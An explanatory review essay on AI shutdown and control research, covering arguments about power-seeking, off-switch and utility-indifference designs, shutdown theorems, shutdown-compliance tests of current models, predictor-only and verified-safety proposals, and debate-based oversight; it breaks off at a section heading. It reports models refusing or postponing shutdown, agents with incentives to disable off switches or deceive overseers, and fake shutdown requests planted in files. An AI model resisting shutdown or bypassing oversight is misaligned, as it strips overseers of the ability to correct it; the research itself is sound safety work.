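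Like Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky and Soares think developers will get only one chance, because they can practise only on systems too weak to overpower humanity. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the broader position the "extinction doctrine" and contrasts it with a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect equally rapid progress but assume that a superintelligence's operators will be able to control it. The two camps can therefore agree about how powerful AI will become but disagree about whether training can give it the right goals.

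Small experiments show that the problem Yudkowsky and Soares describe can occur. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways it happens. In the first, developers reward something that only resembles what they want. An AI that earned points for hitting green blocks along a boat-race course learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Another, trained on human ratings to grasp an object, learned to place its hand so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

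An accurate reward does not always prevent the problem, because the system may learn a different goal that happened to earn the same reward. A system trained on mazes whose exits always had a green arrow might learn to look for arrows rather than exits. David Ackley and Michael Littman observed something similar in a simulation of evolving agents. Trees hid the agents from predators, and the agents evolved such a strong attraction to trees that those past reproductive age would starve rather than leave them.

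These cases show that training can miss its target, but the systems were simple, and Carlsmith notes that such failures are generally easy to fix in weak systems. The comparison with evolution is also limited, because developers can inspect a system's behaviour, retrain it and penalise attempts to seize power, whereas evolution had no such purpose and often rewarded power-seeking. Evolution shows that selection can produce unexpected goals, but not how often deliberate training will do so or how harmful the results will be.

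### Thorstad's three claims

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that discussions of instrumental convergence run together three claims of increasing strength:

- **Goal realization:** certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
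- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad grants that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals weighs one against another. Anyone who argues that power-seeking AI would lead to catastrophe must therefore show that AI systems would care so little about human disempowerment that they would accept it in order to gain power.

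The argument needs an AI that hardly minds disempowering people, or one that values some other goal so highly that success would outweigh the harm. Thorstad does not think the usual evidence of misalignment shows that AI would be like this. An AI that valued green tea slightly too highly, for example, would be misaligned but harmless. He expects broader training to make such extreme errors less likely. To illustrate, he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

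This exchange shows that the model can recognise the right answer, but it is much weaker evidence of what a system would do when it acts on its own and has a great deal to gain. Carlsmith had already argued that a capable system will probably understand the intended goal, and that the hard part is making it pursue that goal for its own sake. Thorstad himself notes that a system with harmful goals would have reason to hide them.

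Thorstad also makes three objections to the theorem about shutdown. The first is that showing an AI would avoid shutdown does not show that it would try to disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense, but they do not prove it. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. The objection weakens the argument that AI would cause human extinction more than the argument that people would lose control of it, because people cannot stop a system that successfully resists shutdown, even if it does not try to rule them.

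His next objection is that the result depends on how one counts states. Suppose the designers of the decision tree replace Off with a sealed "Dreamland" of nine harmless states, in each of which the agent counts sheep slightly differently. The tree now has twelve final states, and the best one lies in Dreamland in three-quarters of the rearrangements. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would choose Dreamland. If that seems absurd because the nine states hardly differ, it is also doubtful that counting states reveals much about shutdown. Defenders could reply that realistic goals concern the outside world, where staying active does leave more distinct outcomes open. That is plausible, but it relies on an assumption about the agent's goals, which the theorem was meant to avoid.

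Finally, Thorstad argues that counting possible goals does not predict how an agent will behave. He gives the example of his own preference for helping an old woman across the street over robbing her. Swapping the values he places on those two outcomes would make him a robber, but that does not mean he came close to being one, because his upbringing shaped his values. Adding more crimes to the list of possible outcomes would increase the number of ways to rearrange his values that would make him a criminal, but it would not make him more dangerous. Training likewise favours some goals over others. I think this is his strongest objection, though it leaves open how strongly training favours the right goals.

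### Tarsney's partial defence

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) responds to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. Tarsney also assumes we don't know an agent's goals, but he allows any ranking of final outcomes and drops the assumption that rewards add up over time. He measures power by the range of results an agent could bring about, including results it could only make more or less probable. If one situation offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first expands the agent's possibilities in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it and may give something up or take a risk to get there.

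Survival roughly fits this pattern. An agent that stays on could usually do nothing, which would produce the same result as being shut down, or it could do something else. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence has some truth to it.

Real choices, however, usually open some possibilities and close others, so the agent's preferences matter. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, with the rest at one-sixth each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome should take the first option, which rules that outcome out, while an agent that likes only one should take the second, which gives it a one-in-two chance of getting that outcome instead of one in three. Neither option gives more power in a sense that predicts what both agents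 will do. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can make such predictions without further information about agents' goals.

The exception is an agent that could come close to absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any goal would make this attractive, unless the agent's prospects were already very good or the attempt would set back its goals severely. The argument supports much weaker predictions in a world where many powerful agents hold each other in check. An agent can also have power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping another suggested, so each has complete power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not defer to one another.

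Tarsney's defence does not answer Thorstad's point about training, because it still treats goals as random, and he says the goals of actual systems may be far from random. He adds that a fifty-fifty chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Thorstad shows that the leading arguments fail to establish catastrophic goal pursuit, but he does not show that it is unlikely.

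### The premise that carries the weight

Few participants deny that staying switched on and having resources would help an AI achieve many goals. The argument depends far more on Carlsmith's premise that systems without dangerous goals will be much harder to build than ones that only appear safe. If training reliably gives AI a strong concern for people and a willingness to accept correction, the usefulness of power does little harm, just as the usefulness of money does not turn most people into bank robbers. If training often fails to do this, a capable system may need only an easy opportunity to resist being stopped.

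Evidence about this premise has to come from trained systems. The most informative tests would put a system in situations unlike its training and vary how much it could gain by breaking a rule, because restraint when power is hard to gain is weak evidence of restraint when it is easy to gain. Researchers have begun to run shutdown tests on real models. If a system resisted in order to finish a task, that would support the weaker claim that capable AI would resist shutdown, but it would not show a willingness to disempower humanity.

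Thorstad's account predicts that errors in learned goals will become rarer and milder across generations of models as training covers more situations. Yudkowsky and Soares expect good behaviour in training to be a poor guide to what a system will do once it has options it lacked in training. A fall in observed misbehaviour would support Thorstad's account, but less so if models can recognise when they are being tested. Researchers would then need to examine a system's internal workings to find out whether it rejects harmful plans because of its goals, never considers them, or is waiting for a better opportunity.

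## Designs that would let people stop or correct an AI

If training leaves a system with goals its developers did not intend, the developers will want to switch it off or change it once they notice. Since 2010, researchers have tried to design agents that would accept this even when able to prevent it. Some proposals make the system unsure what people want, so that it treats an attempt to stop it as evidence of what they want. Others adjust its goals so that it has nothing to gain or lose from shutdown, or rank obedience above its task. Most come with proofs that depend on conditions a real system may not meet.

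### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that a robot sent for coffee would have a reason to resist being switched off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He proposes giving the robot the goal of doing what people want while leaving it unsure what that is. If someone then reaches for the off switch, the robot has evidence that it was about to do something harmful, so stopping serves its goal.

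Russell and his co-authors turned this idea into a simple model. In the game that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed, a robot is considering an action but does not know its value to a human. It has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling the off switch.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait, and the human then either allows it or switches the robot off.

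Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 to people with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, so switching itself off, which is worth 0, would be better. But if the robot waits for a human who never makes mistakes, the human will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, more than acting at once or switching off.

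Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. The robot then gains 10 with probability 0.6(1 − e) and loses 20 with probability 0.4e, so waiting is worth 6 − 14e. Waiting is still better than switching off as long as the human errs less than about 43 per cent of the time.

Now suppose the robot has better evidence and puts the probability of a good outcome at 0.95.

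| Robot's option | Good outcome has probability 0.6 | Good outcome has probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 8.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a faultless human | 6 | 9.5 |
| Wait for a human who errs with probability e | 6 − 14e | 9.5 − 10.5e |

Waiting is now better than acting only if 9.5 − 10.5e is more than 8.5, so e must be below about 0.095. A human who is wrong one time in ten is a good enough supervisor for the unsure robot but not for the confident one. If the robot were certain that the action was good, waiting would be worth 10(1 − e), and any chance of human error would give it a reason to bypass the human.

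The confident robot is still trying to help. If its figure of 95 per cent is correct, people are better off on average when it ignores a supervisor who errs one time in ten. A robot whose confidence is unjustified is dangerous because it has just as much reason to ignore people, and its mistakes are the ones they most need to stop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as doubtful as possible, because doubt beyond what the evidence supports makes it less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from.

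### What the off-switch game leaves out

A machine should sometimes ignore a person who tries to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off button. Their model allows for this because the machine's deference depends on how good the human's judgement is. But the machine has to estimate that judgement itself, and if it underestimates people, it will override them when it shouldn't. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs the machine may hold and any pattern of human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

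The game also makes the human's decision the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn more and then decide for itself. As a machine learns more about people, it has less to learn from a person's decision to stop it, so its incentive to defer may weaken. Some incentive may remain even if the machine knows exactly what people value, because the person may know something about the situation that the machine does not.

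*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) raises a deeper objection, that developers may go wrong in telling the machine how to find out what people want. Uncertainty makes a machine correctable only about the things it is uncertain about. The paper imagines a machine that must maximise people's internal satisfaction but does not know what satisfies them. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because their protests would not change its view of what counts as satisfaction.

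### Corrigibility and utility indifference

Soares and colleagues wanted agents that accept correction even when their goals are wrong. Besides accepting correction and shutdown, a corrigible agent in their definition does not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other systems. To make the problem manageable, they studied an agent with a shutdown button and set five requirements:

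1. The agent shuts down when people press the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop them from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get people to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

A natural first attempt is to reward the agent for its normal work if nobody presses the shutdown button and for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose normal work is worth 10 points and the agent expects people to press the button half the time. If shutting down is worth 2 points, the agent expects 6 points, so it would give up 1 point to disable the button and get 9. If shutting down is worth 16 points, it expects 13, so it would give up 1 point to make sure somebody presses the button and get 15. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might do harm on purpose so that people would shut it down.

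The rewards therefore have to stay balanced as the agent's prospects change. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, had proposed a way to do this in *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. An ordinary AI would try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard, but one indifferent to the explosion would have no reason to.

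In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the designers add a correction to the agent's reward for shutting down. The correction equals what the agent would expect to earn if nobody pressed the button, minus what it would expect to earn from shutting down. In the example with a shutdown reward of 2 points, the correction is 8, so both outcomes are worth 10. Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down when people press the button and will not give up any reward to make a press more or less likely. Until people press the button, it behaves exactly like an agent that is sure nobody ever will.

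This last property makes the design fail. Suppose the agent is writing software to run heavy machinery on a building site. Because it plans as if shutdown will never happen, it will make no effort to ensure that the machinery obeys a shutdown command, which violates the fourth requirement.

Such an agent can also have a reason to press its own button. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches. If it first builds a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, and the agent calculates that it can expect 10. It therefore builds the arm, as if pressing the button after tails could prevent tails. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve this problem, but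 consider the agent's neglect of successor systems harder to fix.

Even a perfectly obedient agent needs to know what shutting down involves. If it is halfway through constructing a building, stopping every machine immediately could endanger people nearby, but dismantling everything it has built could keep parts of the agent running for days. Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet solved even this simplified problem.

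### Thornley's shutdown theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked whether the difficulty affects agents in general, including those that do not maximise a numerical score. His paper *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems that show which features of an agent create the difficulty.

One theorem shows that an agent will try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers the outcome in which nobody does, and will try to cause a press if it prefers the opposite. The proof assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, has consistent preferences, prefers a higher chance of getting what it wants, and is not averse to the act of tampering with the button.

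Another theorem explains why a useful agent will usually have such a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it has no preference between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2, the theorem implies that it must prefer a short run with 4 facts to that same long run. The agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence when it shuts down.

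The remaining theorem concerns patience, the willingness to accept a worse result now for a better one later. A useful agent needs some patience. Thornley proved that a patient agent will in some cases also accept a worse result now in order to control the button later, and that more patient agents will accept worse results to do so.

An agent that is sure to leave its shutdown button alone must therefore violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley examines each condition, looking for a violation that would keep an agent both safe and useful. An obvious option is to train the agent to dislike tampering with the button, but he doubts that developers could tell whether the dislike was general and strong enough to hold in every likely situation.

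Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. He argues that a request to shut down is a sign that carrying on may be disastrous, so an agent that cares about people's wishes will see a difference between tampering before a request and tampering after one. This is a form of Russell's argument for deference and has the same weakness, since the agent must already care about people and must interpret the request correctly. As with the arguments about power-seeking, Thorstad replies that Thornley has to show that trained agents would lack this concern.

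### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley's own solution is to drop completeness, the condition that an agent must either prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Without it, an agent can have a preferential gap, meaning that it does not rank the options at all. Someone choosing between two very different careers may have no preference, and still have none if one of them paid a pound a year more, whereas someone exactly indifferent would then prefer the better-paid career.

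One proposal is to train agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would prefer 4 facts to 3 in either a short run or a long one, but would have no preference between a short run and a long one. It would then have no reason to give anything up to make its shutdown come earlier or later.

Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, tested a training method for this in 2026. According to Thorstad, their agents moved around a small grid collecting coins and could press a button that made the game last longer. The reward encouraged the agents to choose each game length equally often and to collect as many coins as possible in whatever time they had. They came close to the maximum on both measures.

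Thorstad objects to how much Cullen and colleagues' agent gives up. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and two in a long one. An ordinary agent will extend the game and get two, while theirs will extend it half the time and average 1.5. If the long game offered 100 coins, their agent would average 50.5 instead of 100. It would still get a perfect score for usefulness, because the score is based only on how close it comes to the best result for each length. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

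The agent's random choice also gives only limited protection, because the agent still delays the end of the game half the time when it loses nothing by doing so. Its lack of preference removes a motive to fight over the button, but people would need some other way to make it stop when they press the button.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines preferential gaps with Russell's approach. In its version of the game, a person tells the machine what they want done and whether to shut down, and the machine can block or cause its own shutdown. The design requires the machine's preferences about tasks to be independent of its preferences about shutdown.

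### Ranking obedience above the task

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, claims in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) that his design meets all five of the 2015 requirements. He first proves that no agent that maximises a single stream of reward can meet them all in every environment where it can switch itself off, tamper with its reward, and reach disastrous states that its reward scores as good. He therefore gives the agent five separate scores. In order of priority, they reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and being useful at the task.

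The weights on these scores are far enough apart that success at the task cannot make up for disobedience. Suppose the weights are 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1. On the score weighted 10, an agent gets +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval, so disobeying lowers its total by 20 points. It could gain at most 12 points for honesty, 5 for avoiding irreversible effects and 2 for usefulness, if usefulness ranges from −1 to 1. Those gains add up to only 19 points, so the agent waits.

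Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, this agent waits however confident it is and however poor the human's judgement. This solves the problem of a confident machine refusing to wait, but the agent would also wait for the toddler's permission to drive on. It also avoids a problem that Nayebi notes about the game in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). The human and the machine in that game each see only part of the situation, and giving the human more information can make the machine less willing to wait.

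Nayebi proves that an agent can be corrigible and still do harm on average. To show that his agent benefits people, he assumes that the human switches it off whenever acting looks worse than stopping, and that immediate shutdown is not harmful on average. A system flying an aircraft would not meet the second assumption.

For a single decision, the guarantee tolerates some error in the scores the agent has learned. The maximum probability of failure rises in proportion to the error and falls as the gaps between the weights widen. For a series of decisions, the proof requires much more. Each safety margin, such as the one point that separates 20 from 19, must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest total score possible in one step and γ is how much the agent values a reward one step ahead relative to the same reward now. The smallest margin is always less than the fourth weight, which is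 less than a quarter of M, because M includes four weights at least that large. So γ must be below 1/9, which means the proof covers only agents that value a reward one step ahead at less than a ninth of its present value. This is the trade-off with patience that Thornley described, and the theorem does not cover an agent that can plan a long project.

In Nayebi's design, every system the agent creates inherits the same five scores. If an attacker rewrites the scores, no general test can determine whether the altered agent will ever misbehave, because such a test would solve the halting problem. People can still check the agent's behaviour efficiently over a limited number of steps.

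Nayebi regards the remaining difficulty as an ordinary machine-learning problem, that of learning accurate scores. He suggests measuring obedience by the probability that a language model assigns to stopping, and truthfulness by its answers to factual test questions. He says his suggested measures of honesty and side effects work for chats of about 4,000 tokens, or word fragments, but that agents working for hours will need richer data. Soares and colleagues had already objected that penalties for deception encourage a capable agent to look for forms of deception the penalty misses. The same could happen with Nayebi's scores, so his approach depends on whether they remain accurate when a capable system tries to maximise them.

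### From proofs to trained models

The proofs take an agent's preferences as given, but a developer cannot directly write a set of weights or a preferential gap into a current language model. Cullen and colleagues come closest to solving this problem because they trained agents to have the property they wanted. Their study, subtitled *Generalizing stochastic choice in RL agents and LLMs*, extends the work to large language models. But choosing at random how long to run is only part of corrigibility, and none of these results shows how to train a current general-purpose model to accept correction reliably in all the work people give it.

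Thornley and others have since measured how current models respond when people tell them to stop. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work, mostly on programming tasks, and had a model continue from there. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or check a digital signature that proved the request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests of seven models, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent in recorded sessions with real developers. The highest rate was 11.7 per cent, for the open-weights model Qwen 3.8 27B, and no model complied every time in every setting.

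In about 61 per cent of the failures in the developer sessions, the model had already checked the signature and confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models responded that they wanted to finish their work first. Others agreed to stop but used the command for postponing, which looks more like confusion than resistance.

The designs discussed above mostly assume that the AI can tell who is ordering it to shut down. On the harder set of tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5 complied with every shutdown request until Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, after which it ignored 23 per cent of them. They also hid fake shutdown requests in files the models were reading, where the right response was to keep working. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests, while Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none. Making a model more suspicious of shutdown requests can protect it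 from strangers who plant messages, but it may also lead the model to ignore its owner.

The low failure rates are encouraging, but little was at stake in these tests beyond an unfinished programming task. The tests also measure only how often a model stops, whereas the theorems concern whether it would have a reason not to stop.

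## The case for control through limits, testing and oversight

Many engineers do not expect any one design to keep AI under control. They treat control as a matter of degree and combine several imperfect safeguards, so that if one fails another can limit the damage. Aviation and nuclear power already work this way. Their regulators require a low rate of failure, since nobody can prove that nothing will go wrong. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites US limits of one fatality per 100,000 flight hours and one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

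Failure rates can also fall a long way. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. But engineers learned partly from the bridges that fell, and Yampolskiy thinks AI developers will not get the chance to learn from their failures.

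The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities that grew out of a conference with participants from 11 countries, applies the idea of layers to AI. It divides the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and intervening after release.

An additional safeguard adds the most protection when it fails for different reasons from the others. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten, and their failures are independent, only one in a thousand gets past all three. But if 5 per cent of dangerous actions exploit a weakness that all three share, at least 5 per cent get through, fifty times as many. AI safeguards often share weaknesses, for example when developers use copies of one model both to do the work and to check it.

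### Systems that predict but do not act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who founded the nonprofit LawZero, proposes building highly intelligent systems that are not agents. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues break agency into three parts: the actions available to a system, how much it pursues goals, and its intelligence. They want to limit the first two and increase the third.

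*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system with two components. One, the world model, takes in observations and generates theories that might explain them. The other, the predictor, uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Scientists could use such a system to generate and test hypotheses, and developers could use it to check the agents they build. When an agent proposed an action, the predictor would estimate the probability of harm, and the action would go ahead only if that estimate was below a limit people had set.

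The main reason to expect such a system to have no goals of its own is how it would be trained. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* attributes part of the danger in current models to their training as assistants, which rewards them for pleasing people and so for caring about the effects of what they write. The predictor's training would reward only accuracy. A prediction can still influence events, as when a forecast changes the result of an election, so Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the predictor what would happen in an imagined world where it does not exist. It would then gain nothing from a self-fulfilling forecast. They also claim that the training objective has a single best solution, so more computing power would bring the system closer to it.

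In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio said that such a predictor might withhold what it knows but would not lie. He thinks dangerous agency is unlikely to emerge by accident because agents make up an exponentially small share of possible predictors. This argument has the same weakness Thorstad found in the shutdown theorem, because counting possible systems does not show which ones training will produce. The argument from the training objective is stronger, but it describes an ideal solution that a real network can only approximate.

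Bengio's group put the argument into mathematical form in June 2026, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents that work as a formal safety case. Companies mostly want agents, but Bengio now believes the predictor could become a capable agent without losing its guarantees. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that critics think the approach would be less technically solid in practice and could arrive too late to matter. Even an honest predictor can be wrong, and one that underestimates a certain kind of harm will approve it every time.

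### Proofs about a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to provide a quantitative guarantee, which they think testing alone cannot give. Their "guaranteed safe AI" has three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what the designers are unsure about.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
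- **A verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it will not.

For a driverless car, the specification would be a ranked set of rules about collisions and lawful driving. The world model would cover the road, the weather, the car's own parts and how other people behave. If monitors detected that conditions no longer matched the model, a simpler backup system would take over and follow a smaller set of essential rules.

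Undecidability does not rule this out, because the verifier has to deal with only one system. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a few hundred lines of code can check one, so people could let a powerful AI search for the proof and trust only the checker.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe for n steps will actually be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90 per cent over a hundred steps but only 37 per cent over a thousand.

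Dalrymple and colleagues expect some readers to object that the world is too complex to model accurately. They reply that every safety method makes assumptions about the world and that theirs are stated openly. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate models are possible. This second reply is weaker, because an attacker needs a model good enough for only one plan to succeed, while the verifier needs one that covers every plan that might do harm.

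Writing the specification may be harder still. Engineers write precise rules for aircraft controllers, but nobody has precisely defined "harmful advice" for a chatbot, and a capable system may exploit any measurable substitute for that definition. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest starting with narrower tasks, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

A British government agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has been testing the approach with a £59 million programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand the consequences of other AI systems' actions and keep them within safe limits. ARIA hoped to show that powerful AI should be deployed only through such gatekeepers. In May 2026 the programme's director, Nora Ammann, reported in a revised *Safeguarded AI* that AI had advanced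 faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training specialised models to building general verification tools. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to help prove software and hardware secure.

This narrower goal has a better record. Ammann cites a US military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a manned helicopter. Proving that a general-purpose AI will not harm people is harder and is left to later work.

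### Planning under built-in constraints

Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes building limits into the way a system plans. A world model predicts the results of possible plans, a set of cost functions scores those results, and the system searches for the plan with the lowest cost and carries it out. Designers would fix some of the cost functions so that learning could not change them. For example, a fixed cost function might assign a very high cost to a household robot moving its arm quickly near a person while holding a knife.

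Training gives a language model a tendency to behave well, but an unusual request may get around it. In LeCun's design, the system would check every plan against fixed constraints before acting, whatever anyone asked it to do. He expects engineers to get these constraints right through gradual refinement, as they did with the turbojet.

However, the constraints apply to predicted results, so they fail when the predictions are wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate prediction does not by itself make a world model safe, because errors in observation, memory, evaluation or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions. Planning makes the problem worse, because a search for the plan with the best predicted result will tend to find the model's mistakes. Suppose a system considers 10,000 plans, all of which would break a safety rule, and its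 model wrongly clears one in a thousand. About ten plans will look acceptable, and the system will choose one of them.

LeCun's proposal and guaranteed safe AI therefore share two weak points, the world model and the rules. Guaranteed safe AI adds an independent check on whether the system meets its rules.

### Limits on access and permissions

Developers can give an agent only the files and tools its task requires, restrict who may use a model (as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.2), or require separate approval for payments and other consequential actions.

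In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) argues that such limits matter more than limits on intelligence. He simulated agents that make progress by testing ideas. An agent of intelligence β picks the best available idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the ideas would help, the agent's chance of choosing a useful one is β + (1 − β)r. When useful ideas are very rare, an agent with β = 0.9 finds them almost nine times as fast as one with β = 0.1. The advantage cannot exceed ninefold because every agent takes equally long to test an idea.

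Luuk then made some steps wait for authorisation. In the simulation of purely digital work, the smarter agent's advantage fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Approval takes equally long for both agents, but the smarter one wastes little time otherwise, so waiting makes up a much larger share of its total time.

The simulation assumes that the agent cannot get around the approval step or persuade the person responsible for it. Luuk expects the protection to be weaker in purely digital fields, where an agent can test ideas very quickly. In his model, even an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time to finish in the physical world but only 9.4 in the digital one.

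Restricting who may use a model also fails once a similar model is freely available. ARIA's original plan assumed that AI with dangerous civilian and military uses might not become openly available, but the agency now says events have disproved this. Some developers use methods designed to keep a model's work safe even if the model is trying to undermine them.

### Human oversight and help from other models

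A person who approves an AI's actions may have little control over them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what a reviewer needs: usable evidence, time to assess it, the authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds expertise, a correct understanding of the situation and a willingness to act. An employee with the evidence, time and authority to intervene may still approve everything if they expect trouble for delaying a project.

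These conditions are becoming harder to meet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by Bengio, reports that agents are carrying out longer sequences of actions with less oversight, although they remain unreliable on complex tasks. People therefore need to choose where in a sequence to check an agent's work, and to limit what it can do between checks.

Reviewers also need help with work they cannot judge themselves. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Geoffrey Irving and others proposed one such method, debate, in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that pointing out a flaw is easier than hiding one.

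Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate between AI models helps people reach correct answers, in experiments with 507 participants. Each judge chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half of the judges began with a mistaken view. Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a single adviser arguing for one answer produced no improvement. Combining several people's judgements by weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

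Debate therefore helped, but judges who read a debate were still wrong more than 40 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Among AI judges, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 per cent, though that fall could be due to chance.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined when debate helps AI judges. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly because judges approved fewer wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge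 at spotting errors, and the judge mostly repeated the critic's claims without checking them.

Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They also chose problems whose answers a program can check, so they could measure the judges' accuracy. A judge has much less to check when deciding whether a research plan is sensible or a policy is wise, and people need help most with such questions.

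### When the overseen model outgrows its overseer

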